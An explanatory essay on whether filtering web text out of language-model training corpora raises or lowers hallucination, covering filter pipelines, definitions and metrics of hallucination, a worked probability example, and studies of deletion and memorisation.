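# Does removing dubious text from training data make language models hallucinate more?

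## How web text is filtered and what counts as hallucination

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words and comes mostly from public web pages. Much of what they collect is spam, menus and repeated boilerplate, so they filter it, deleting a large part before training starts. When a user asks the finished model for an obscure person's date of birth, it may reply with a wrong date in a fluent, complete sentence. This well-known fault is commonly called hallucination, and the usual view is that cleaner training text reduces it. But there is also an argument that filtering can increase hallucination, because it removes facts and common associations along with the rubbish, and a model that lacks them may invent more. To judge that argument, a reader needs to know how filters select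 pages to delete and which errors researchers count as hallucinations.

### From probabilities to sentences

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the training program feeds it a passage from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that might come next. The program compares this forecast with the token that does come next and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. After each batch of predictions the program nudges the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the cost. The model's probability for a whole sentence is a product, in which the bar means "given":

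P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This procedure does not take into account whether text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the corpus has no true-or-false labels, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Suppose forty pages discuss whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, and thirty of them wrongly say yes. A model gets the lowest average penalty by putting about three quarters of its probability on yes. Models therefore learn the errors and outdated information in a corpus along with its knowledge, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes. But false text is only one source of false answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining creates statistical pressure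 to produce falsehoods even when the corpus is error-free.

The model gives a probability for each possible next token. Separate software, the decoder, picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Suppose the passage is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the answer is Canberra every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten answer Sydney.

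Temperature adjusts the odds of that draw. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three cities get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 they get 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the less likely cities come up more often. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.8 and no change of temperature, Canberra and Sydney stay in the draw and Melbourne drops out.

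A model can write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" after giving Sydney a probability of only 0.3, and the sentence reads the same as it would at a higher probability, so a confident tone is poor evidence of a high probability. Random sampling is also not necessarily the cause of most errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions under greedy decoding and under four combinations of temperature and top-p. The Llama models they tested gave identically worded answers across settings only 34% of the time, but the researchers' label for the outcome (broadly, what kind of error it was, if any) agreed 85% of the time.

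### What the filters go by

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) complain in *Dolma* that commercial developers rarely describe their training data, so most of what outsiders know about filtering comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one open model, describes each stage of its data pipeline. The raw text comes mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other projects use much the same stages, though not always in the same order.

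Developers first use extraction software to recover the running text from a stored web page, a file of code in which the article sits among menus, advertisements and buttons. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found menus and advertisements in it, so they extracted the text from the raw pages themselves. Around this point developers also drop whole sites by their address. Penedo and colleagues used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed at fraudulent and adult sites, plus a score for suspicious words in the address. They warn that common blocklists also catch popular blogging platforms, and that cruder word rules easily block medical and legal pages.

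Next, a small classifier estimates the language of each page. For their English corpus, Soldaini and colleagues kept pages with an English score of at least 0.5. Penedo and colleagues dropped any page whose best-scoring language scored below 0.65, which usually meant the page had no natural text.

The next step applies hand-written rules about form. The *Olmo 3* rules delete pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or contain stock spam phrases. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a common rule that requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". A bare table of names and birth dates fails this rule, even if every date is right. Penedo and colleagues also remove single lines, such as a comment counter or a "Home"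 button, and discard the page if this removes more than 5% of it.

Deduplication removes copies. *Olmo 3* describes three passes. The first computes a fingerprint of each page's full text and deletes pages with identical fingerprints. The second uses MinHash, a method that boils each page down to a short sketch so that a computer can find near-copies cheaply; from each cluster of near-copies the developers keep the page with the latest crawl date. The third looks inside pages for any string of 500 bytes or more that occurs repeatedly, and cuts the repeats while leaving at least one occurrence in the corpus. (These passes and the rules before them took the Olmo 3 web collection from 252.6 billion pages to 9.7 billion.)

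Deduplication matters to this question because it changes how often a statement appears in the training data. A fact repeated in forty copies of one press release may appear only once afterwards, while forty articles that report the fact in their own words all remain. *Olmo 3* also treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of a good page. Deduplication discards that sign, and the developers later restored some repetition for pages with high quality scores.

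Those scores come from a quality filter, a classifier trained to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web text. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another pipeline, explains that rules can remove noise, but catching weak content in well-formed sentences generally takes a classifier. For Olmo 3, the good examples came from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from the forum Reddit, and from three sets of instructions and chatbot conversations. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of web text that had already passed the rules. The classifier responds to words and short phrases, so its score measures how closely a text's wording resembles the good examples, and a clear account of a quack cure can score higher than a correct repair tip in broken English.

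Soldaini and colleagues object to the name "quality filter" because such filters select by "criteria that are inherently ideological". They also had scores ranking pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, and were surprised to find that applying the rules about form left the proportions of high, medium and low scorers unchanged, so a page can apparently satisfy those rules without resembling Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues avoided learned quality filters for fear of adding bias.

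The remaining filters remove text by subject. Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers on a public set of toxic comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and deleted individual sentences that scored above a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text that could help someone build a biological weapon. The filter first selects pages that contain more than two terms from a technical list, and a classifier then reviews those pages. It is meant to remove correct information about pathogens, so being accurate does not keep a page in the training data.

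"Dubious" can mean false, unreliable or merely worthless, and this pipeline mostly removes worthless text. Truth filters, which delete text because its claims are false, are rare, though there are partial exceptions. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports using language models to score every web document on eight criteria, including factual accuracy. *Limite 1B* (2026), on a small model for mathematics, describes estimating the share of documents with clear logical or mathematical errors and filtering to limit such errors. Even these methods rely on a model or a sample check to judge accuracy, and a scoring model can make the same mistakes as the text it scores. Mohri and colleagues identify the hard case as non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data. Rules about form would let it through, and a quality filter might well score it highly.

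### Fabrications and learned falsehoods

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai and colleagues add that the model states them confidently. Many papers use the term more loosely. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. By "confident" Kim and colleagues mean only that the answer expresses no doubt, whatever probability the model assigned to it.

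A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition covers two errors that should be separated when studying filtering, because they have different causes. A fabrication is a hallucination that no training text asserted. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which look very much like fabrications. A learned falsehood is a false statement that the model repeats because its training text asserted it, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

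Some writers would not call the second kind hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training text or with the user's input. Under that definition, a false answer that agrees with the training text is only a factual error. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a similar complaint from Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online. Caulfield says the word used to mean "stuff made up out of nothing" and has lost its value now that people apply it to every mistake. The distinction is sound, but a false birth date misleads a user equally whichever kind it is, and a comparison that left out learned falsehoods would miss the most obvious benefit that filtering could bring.

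Filtering can reduce learned falsehoods while increasing fabrications. Suppose a forum page about a minor chess player gives his birthplace correctly but his birth year wrongly, and no other page mentions either. A model that has absorbed the page gets the place right and repeats the wrong year, which is one learned falsehood. Deleting the page removes that falsehood, but also the only source for the birthplace. If the next model answers both questions anyway, it will probably produce two fabrications; if it abstains, it produces none. A single score for false answers would rise in the first case and fall in the second, but it wouldn't show which kind of error had changed.

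The kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. The direct test is to search the training corpus for the false statement, but outsiders can do this only if the corpus is open. An easier test is to repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes fabrication in short answers as output that is arbitrary or contradicts itself when the user repeats the question. For example, OpenAI reports that a popular chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all wrong. This test can fail because a model may give the same fabricated answer each time, and a corpus that contradicts itself can also produce unstable answers.

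Bang and colleagues use a neater workaround for one class of questions, asking about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". No training text describes the animal, so any description of it must be a fabrication.

### Counting false answers

Most tests of factual knowledge give a model a fixed list of questions and sort its replies. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer, such as "I don't know." The remaining replies are wrong, apart from a few borderline ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 specialist questions, including one that requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8; "28.0" counts as wrong and "25" as partially correct.

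The hallucination rate in this test measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm behind the test, describes it as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. The formula in the paper by Jackson and colleagues also counts partially correct answers in the divisor. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 / (20 + 30), or 40%. A second model gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60. Its rate is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. Both models give 20 wrong answers, but the second has a lower rate because it gets fewer questions right and abstains on more.

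Other researchers divide by something else. Bang and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model tried to answer. OpenAI uses the share of all questions. On the same two models the three formulas disagree about which is worse:

| Wrong answers as a share of | 50 right, 20 wrong, 30 abstentions | 20 right, 20 wrong, 60 abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| wrong answers and abstentions | 40% | 25% |
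| attempted questions | 29% | 50% |
| all questions | 20% | 20% |

With real models the gap can be wide enough for every formula to agree. OpenAI compares two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The first formula gives 99% and 33%. Accuracy alone would have put o4-mini slightly ahead. (Newer models do much better on the Artificial Analysis test, where the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.)

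Suppose the first model in the table was trained on an unfiltered corpus, and filtering removes the source of 30 of its 50 right answers. If a new model trained on the filtered corpus abstains on those 30 questions, it matches the second model in the table, and the hallucination rate falls from 40% to 25% even though the number of false answers stays the same. If the new model instead guesses wrongly on all 30, it has lost the same knowledge but gives 50 wrong answers and abstains 30 times, so the rate rises to 62.5%.

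Whether a model guesses or abstains depends heavily on things other than the corpus. Jackson and colleagues instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests score an abstention as a failure, and so favour developers whose models guess. A change in the hallucination rate therefore shows little about the effect of filtering unless the experiment keeps the later training and the wording of the question fixed, and reports the number of false answers alongside the rate.

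## The argument that filtering causes fabrication

The argument runs from a page that a filter deletes to a false sentence that a chatbot later writes. It has five premises:

1. Filters delete text that carries common associations, such as the one between a country and its capital.
2. A model trained without that text gives right continuations a lower probability.
3. The decoder then draws from many continuations that each have a low probability.
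4. These come out as confident fabrications and not as abstentions.
5. This harm outweighs the falsehoods that filtering removes.

Someone could accept the first four premises and still choose to filter, because a filter also removes text that would have taught the model falsehoods. The fifth premise rules out this objection.

Nobody appears to have published all five together. Mohri and colleagues come closest. They report that large enough models, trained for long enough, predict text better after training on unfiltered web pages than on filtered ones, which suggests that the deleted pages held something useful. But they measured prediction loss and benchmark scores, not hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes another part of the argument. It treats the facts in the training text as a subset of all facts, and argues that a model is likely to answer a question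 about a fact outside the subset with a plausible fabrication. A filter that deletes a fact's only source moves that fact outside the subset. The paper also gives reasons to filter, because it lists unverified claims, satire and deliberate misinformation in web text as causes of error.

### Three meanings of "correlated text"

A loose version of the first premise is that filters remove "highly correlated text". The phrase could mean repeated text, words that often occur together, or true text that resembles the dubious text. Filters affect each of these differently.

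Deduplication removes repeated text, which could make models hallucinate more. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) shows that the BLOOM family of models answered trivia questions less accurately when few training documents were relevant to the question. A proven lower bound on hallucination also rises with the share of facts that the training text states only once. Still, a model may learn less from copies of one text than from separate reports of the same fact, so removing copies may do less harm than the number of documents removed suggests.

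Language models learn associations between words that often occur together, and they can learn them even from very poor text. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within web pages and added the scrambled pages to the training data, and their larger models eventually improved. They suggest that a scrambled "The capital of France is Paris" still keeps France and Paris together. If so, a filter that deletes badly written pages also deletes useful associations. But a strong association can also produce a wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt about a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory of special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. A model may pick Einstein because training text links him with the theory so often that the association outweighs the "not", so a weaker association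 would help with questions like this.

The argument applies best to true text that resembles dubious text, because the filter deletes it by mistake. When developers use a quality filter, they keep only the top-scoring fraction of pages, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes, so a correct page worded like poor web text falls below the cutoff. Filters for harmful text can make the same kind of mistake. Stranisci and Hardmeier, in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that these filters leave groups vulnerable to discrimination under-represented.

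Rejected pages do contain facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a standard quality classifier over web text and searched the low-scoring part for pages that gave conflicting answers to the same question, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both answers, which left 1,094 questions. (A "verified" answer here is one that such a source reports, not necessarily a true one.) Without documents or search, the three strongest models failed to recall any verified answer on only 2% to 3% of the questions. One small model, Gemma-4-E2B, failed on 74%. So for a large model, filtering out a page rarely erases the facts on it, presumably because other pages repeat them. But the test was biased towards this result, because a fact found only on rejected pages would have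 failed the check against authoritative sources.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 web pages name the capital of Ruritania, an invented country. Ninety-two say Strelsau, which is right, and eight say Zenda. A model that simply copied these proportions would give Strelsau a probability of 0.92. Real models also generalise: after many sentences about other capitals, a model gives a little probability to any name that could plausibly be one. As a crude stand-in for this, give each of 50 candidate cities, Strelsau and Zenda among them, an extra 0.2 of a page. Statisticians call such an addition a pseudo-count. The probability of a city is then:

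P(city) = (pages naming the city + 0.2) / (all pages + 50 × 0.2)

| Pages left after filtering | Strelsau | Zenda | The other 48 cities together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 right, 8 wrong (no filter) | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 92 right, 0 wrong (truth filter) | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 2 right, 0 wrong (blunt filter) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

A truth filter that deletes only the eight wrong pages improves the answer. The blunt filter also deletes the source of the falsehood the model learned about Zenda, but it raises the combined probability of 48 cities from 0.09 to 0.80, even though no page named any of them.

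The size of that effect depends on the 0.2, which is assumed rather than measured. With a pseudo-count of 0.02, Strelsau would get 0.67 after the blunt filter. With no pseudo-count, two pages that agree would give certainty, and filtering would do no harm. The argument therefore depends on how models generalise from few examples.

The effect also depends on how many correct pages the filter removes. A filter that removes all eight wrong pages can also remove 41 of the 92 right ones before Strelsau's probability falls below the original 0.84. Mohri and colleagues found that the full pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, a public training corpus, kept only 2.1% of the tokens in their sample of Common Crawl. But an English-language filter alone kept only 28.2%, so much of the loss was text in other languages, and clear English pages about a capital probably survive more often than average. In *Deep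 Ignorance*, however, a blocklist that removed about 10% of the training data had little effect on unrelated knowledge.

Mohri and colleagues analyse a similar model without pseudo-counts. In it, every training example votes for its own answer, and examples that resemble the question carry more weight. Let p be the right answer's share of the vote before filtering. Let r be the share of wrong examples that survive the filter, divided by the share of right examples that survive. Their result implies that the right answer's share after filtering is:

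p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

Filtering helps if r is below 1 and hurts if r is above 1. For Ruritania, p is 0.92. The blunt filter keeps no wrong pages, so r is 0 and Strelsau gets the whole vote. A filter that kept half of the wrong pages and a tenth of the right ones would have an r of 5, and Strelsau's share would fall to 0.70. Mohri and colleagues add that very strong filtering may remove every example close to the question, which can make the prediction worse. Any remaining votes then come from distant examples, such as pages about the capitals of other countries. The pseudo-counts in the table simulate that situation.

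### Sampling, guessing and abstaining

Strelsau is still the most likely answer after the blunt filter, with a probability of 0.18, compared with less than 0.02 for each rival. Greedy decoding would always get it right. Plain sampling would get it wrong about four times in five, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 about three times in ten. So the premise that the decoder draws from many unlikely continuations holds only under some settings. Several surveys attribute part of the problem to sampling, and Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) single out high temperatures in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

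*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a different mechanism. A model with little information about a rare fact falls back on a common, generic continuation. For example, it may predict "peasant" for a particular person born in eighteenth-century France. In the Ruritania example, this would make the pseudo-counts uneven. If one famous city had a pseudo-count of 3, its probability after the blunt filter would be 0.20, against 0.15 for Strelsau, and greedy decoding would give the same wrong answer every time. Filtering could therefore cause fabrications even if the premise about unlikely continuations were false, because the decoder here always chooses the most likely option.

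A low probability for the right answer does no harm if the model says that it does not know. OpenAI points out that tests that reward guessing discourage this. Huang and colleagues also blame supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which developers train the model on example instructions and answers. These examples typically give an answer every time, so they do not train the model to decline. Badhe and colleagues report that models often answer questions about rare facts fluently and wrongly, but they also describe later training that makes models hedge or abstain on obscure questions. Whether a model fabricates an answer therefore depends heavily on its training after pretraining.

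Filtering could still affect abstention directly if a model must know about a subject to decline questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises this concern and reports that it did not hold in tests. But those tests covered subjects that developers want a model to avoid, and refusing a forbidden question is a different task from admitting ignorance of a country's capital.

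### The standard view

Surveys of hallucination research generally favour filtering. Huang and colleagues write that it "works directly at the source of hallucinations". They reason that a model trained on many claims that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb will probably repeat them. Alansari and Luqman (2025) use the same example in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. On this view, careful filtering removes the falsehood before the model can learn it, as the truth filter does with Zenda.

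The surveys' evidence is weaker than their confident wording suggests. Huang and colleagues cite GPT-2, whose developers stressed that they used only web pages curated by people; the Pile, a public training corpus; and "textbook-like" data. They also say that up-sampling factual text (showing it to the model more often) has made models more accurate, citing Llama 2. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, cite Llama 2 too, along with GPT-3, whose developers kept the part of Common Crawl that resembled good reference text, and phi-1.5, whose developers generated textbook-like training text. In its passages on filtering, neither survey describes an experiment that compares how often the same model hallucinates when trained on filtered and on unfiltered text.

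Up-sampling deletes no text. If developers showed a model the 92 correct Ruritania pages twice and left the eight wrong ones in, Strelsau would rise to 0.91, a slightly larger gain than the truth filter gives. A critic of filtering who thinks models need to see true statements more often could also cite the Llama 2 result.

The evidence on general performance is better, but mixed. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* that quality filtering usually improves performance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which aggressive filtering made GPT-like models worse at a wide range of tasks, apparently because the filter used a poor proxy for quality. Again, task performance does not measure how often a model gives false answers.

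The surveys also name missing knowledge as a cause of hallucination. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists frequent false statements and a lack of specialist text on law or medicine as separate causes. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that blames phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, on the haemoglobin gene, when the cause is mutations in the PAH gene, which training text mentions less often. They also note that copyright keeps developers from using many books and research papers, and that a model may then fabricate their contents. This is close to the argument against filtering, except that the text is missing because of copyright law and not because a classifier removed it. But for knowledge gaps they propose retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the question, rather than a looser filter. Alansari and Luqman mention that removing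 text that is actually false also has a drawback, because a model trained on too few misleading examples may fail to recognise common misconceptions.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much false text a filter removes and how much true text goes with it. In a small count, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages that matched exam questions in four subjects, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 refuted it; in medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. Of the pages that took a side, 6% to 8% were wrong, close to the eight in 100 for Ruritania. With so few wrong pages, even a perfect truth filter would help only a little, and a careless one can do more harm than good by removing true pages. But exam subjects probably attract fewer popular myths than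 most, and for a claim like the Great Wall being visible from the Moon, false pages could easily outnumber true ones.

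## Do filters remove the text that carries facts?

The first premise is that filters delete text that carries common associations. They certainly delete a great deal. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, ran five filters over it and measured how much was left after each:

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
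| Repetition | pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | pages with at least two words from the list that begins "the", "be", "to" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass these three filters and other similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | pages that also survive deduplication and a quality filter | 2.1% |

The first three figures come from running each filter alone on the whole sample. If the three worked independently, together they would leave 6.4%. RefinedWeb adds further rules and still leaves 13%, so the filters must overlap heavily. A page in Korean, for example, fails both the English filter and the stop-word filter.

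None of the five filters checks whether claims are true, and most of the loss is unrelated to truth because so much of the removed text is not in English. Of the English text, about 46% passes RefinedWeb's other rules and about 7% reaches DCLM-Baseline. The largest proportional cut comes last, when deduplication and the quality filter together delete about five sixths of the remaining English text. The quality filter probably accounts for most of that cut, since a small random sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl.

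Rules about form can also be much stricter than they need to be. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 39.1 billion English web documents, after exact duplicates had been removed. A traditional set of rules kept 32.6% of them, while a looser set kept 87.3%. For the looser set, the researchers dropped the stop-word rule, halved the minimum length to 25 words to keep short snippets of knowledge, and relaxed a rule about alphabetic characters that had been deleting pages full of formulas. Not all the rescued text was worth keeping, because their own quality filter then deleted another 11 billion documents, mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and noise rather than factual errors.

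Deduplication can also delete facts, though less obviously. Li and colleagues looked for pages with nearly the same meaning and found clusters, some with hundreds of thousands of pages, that share a template and differ only in the values filled in. Their examples include tax pages for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for different states. They count these pages as redundant, which they are for teaching a model to write. But the tax rates in Ohio and Iowa are separate facts, and a deleted page may be the only one that states its rate so plainly.

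### Which subjects lose most

If quality filters preferred true text, the size of the cut would matter less. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this on a replica of the filter behind GPT-3, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a high rating for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets with a low one. The two groups' scores showed no significant difference. (The ratings belong to the outlets, so some of the articles from unreliable ones were no doubt accurate.)

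The filter's scores depended heavily on topic. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. For essays from an English exam for foreign learners, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, examined how filters affect different kinds of website. They collected 10.3 million sites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, took one other page from each, and ran ten quality and language filters over those pages. Removing the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a filter built like GPT-3's eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. News sites and research institutions scored well. A filter trained only on Wikipedia gave low scores to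 cleaning services. The filters therefore remove more of the practical knowledge of some trades than of others, regardless of its accuracy.

Filters may also drop rare names. These matter more to the argument than trades do, because a model has few other chances to learn about an obscure person or place. Lucy and colleagues found that language filters can mistake English text for another language when it contains names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. One such filter was 2.4 times as likely to delete a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, though part of that gap comes from subject matter and from pages that actually mix languages.

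A more direct test suggests the opposite. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes inserting invented terms, such as "prosecromeda", into 1,000 ordinary passages of 512 tokens each. A filter based on token frequencies rejected a tenth of the passages only after about seven insertions per passage. Such a filter would therefore probably keep an article that mentions an unusual name a few times. The test is weaker evidence that it would keep a bare list of names, because the passages were otherwise typical prose.

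Selecting training text for general subjects seems to put local knowledge at risk. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) grades text on a six-level scale from highly local, such as council notices, to universal, such as mathematics. Models trained on only the universal text showed a narrower range of knowledge on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The paper names law, social sciences and regional history as the affected subjects.

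How much a filter narrows a corpus depends on what its designers chose as good text. Li and colleagues sorted several corpora into 26 broad topics and calculated each corpus's entropy, which measures how evenly its documents are spread across the topics. Those entropies are equivalent to about 22 equally common topics for Common Crawl, 20 for DCLM and 13 for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected for educational value. DCLM therefore keeps nearly the breadth of the raw web despite its tiny retention rate. But a corpus can cover every broad topic and still lose most of the rare facts within each one, and none of these studies counted facts.

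### Pages that support and pages that refute

The keyword check by Mohri and colleagues comes closer to a count. They searched part of Common Crawl for pages containing keywords from MMLU questions, and GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it, was merely related or had nothing to do with it. These are the average numbers of pages:

| Subject | Support | Refute | Related only | Unrelated |
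|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

In every subject, supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by more than ten to one. Between 78% and 93% of the pages do neither.

Even in medical genetics, the worst of the four subjects, a perfect truth filter would delete fewer than one in a hundred of the matching pages. A blunt filter could delete far more. Suppose the DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept supporting pages at the same rate as English text in general, about 7%. The 2.80 supporting pages per question in medical genetics would fall to 0.2, or one page for every five questions. The real loss is surely smaller, because pages that answer exam questions tend to look like the text that quality filters prefer, and the full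 crawl contains many more pages than the researchers searched. If a filter's choices are as unrelated to truth as the GPT-3 replica's seem to have been, it deletes right and wrong pages at about the same rate. In the voting formula given earlier, r is then close to 1, so the right answer keeps about the same share of the vote. The danger is that fewer pages are left to support it.

The pages that are only related are two to five times as common as the supporting pages, and they can carry an association without stating a fact. For example, a page about a family with cystic fibrosis may never explain how the disease is inherited, but the disease's name still appears near words such as "gene" and "carrier". The first premise is therefore easier to defend for associations than for facts.

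This is weak evidence for a claim about the whole web. Mohri and colleagues call the check very brief, and they chose subjects with rare keywords because those are easier to search for. They also report no human check of the labels, and the refuting pages are so few that a few labelling errors could outnumber them. In astronomy, there were about 30 matching pages per question. If GPT5-mini mislabelled 1% of them, that would be 0.3 pages per question, twice the number it labelled as refuting. Some of the pages labelled "related" could also be false. The researchers expect models trained on the full crawl to learn some inaccuracies in rare cases.

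### Whether deletion removes the association

Deleting a page removes an association only if the rest of the corpus does not supply it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted where greedy decoding reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 25 tokens for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted those passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

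When the researchers deleted only exact copies of each 50-token passage from the training data, the new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. When they instead deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with any of the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

Near copies explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few of the passages that models could still reproduce after deletion, searched the corpus for similar text, and found near copies of every one. After exact deletion, a model could still reproduce a version of the American Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men", which it could easily reconstruct from the many ordinary versions. Models could reproduce other passages because short overlapping phrases remained in the corpus, or because the passages followed a pattern. After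 the strictest deletion, most of the passages they could still reproduce followed a pattern, such as a list of consecutive months or a table of bulk discounts. The researchers found no case of a model recreating a distinctive passage without similar text in the corpus.

A common association is hard to delete by accident. A filter that removes one page about Paris leaves thousands of others. A fact can survive even if every copy of a passage stating it is removed, because other pages may state it in different words. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that strong models could usually recall an answer that appeared on rejected pages.

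That reassurance does not extend to rare facts. Liu and colleagues began with passages that a model had already memorised, and models tend to memorise text that the corpus repeats. A fact that appears on only one page has no near copies. A quality filter may also be more thorough than exact deletion. It scores pages on their wording, so near copies of a badly written page will get similar scores, and a filter that rejects one will probably reject them all.

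Two experiments from 2026 suggest that deletion can fail even when no near copies remain. Both tested fine-tuning, a later training stage, and measured habits of behaviour rather than facts, so they apply to pretraining filters only by analogy. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and picked seven habits the resulting model showed, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, then deleted the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

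For most habits, this worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits, though some more weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them at an earlier stage, as parts of a general assistant manner, and that almost any fine-tuning could bring them out.

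The ranking methods did work in a control test. A model trained on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave harmful or hostile answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples that a language model rated worst brought this to zero, while deleting 6,000 at random brought it only to 13.9%. Deletion therefore works when a behaviour comes only from a distinct set of examples.

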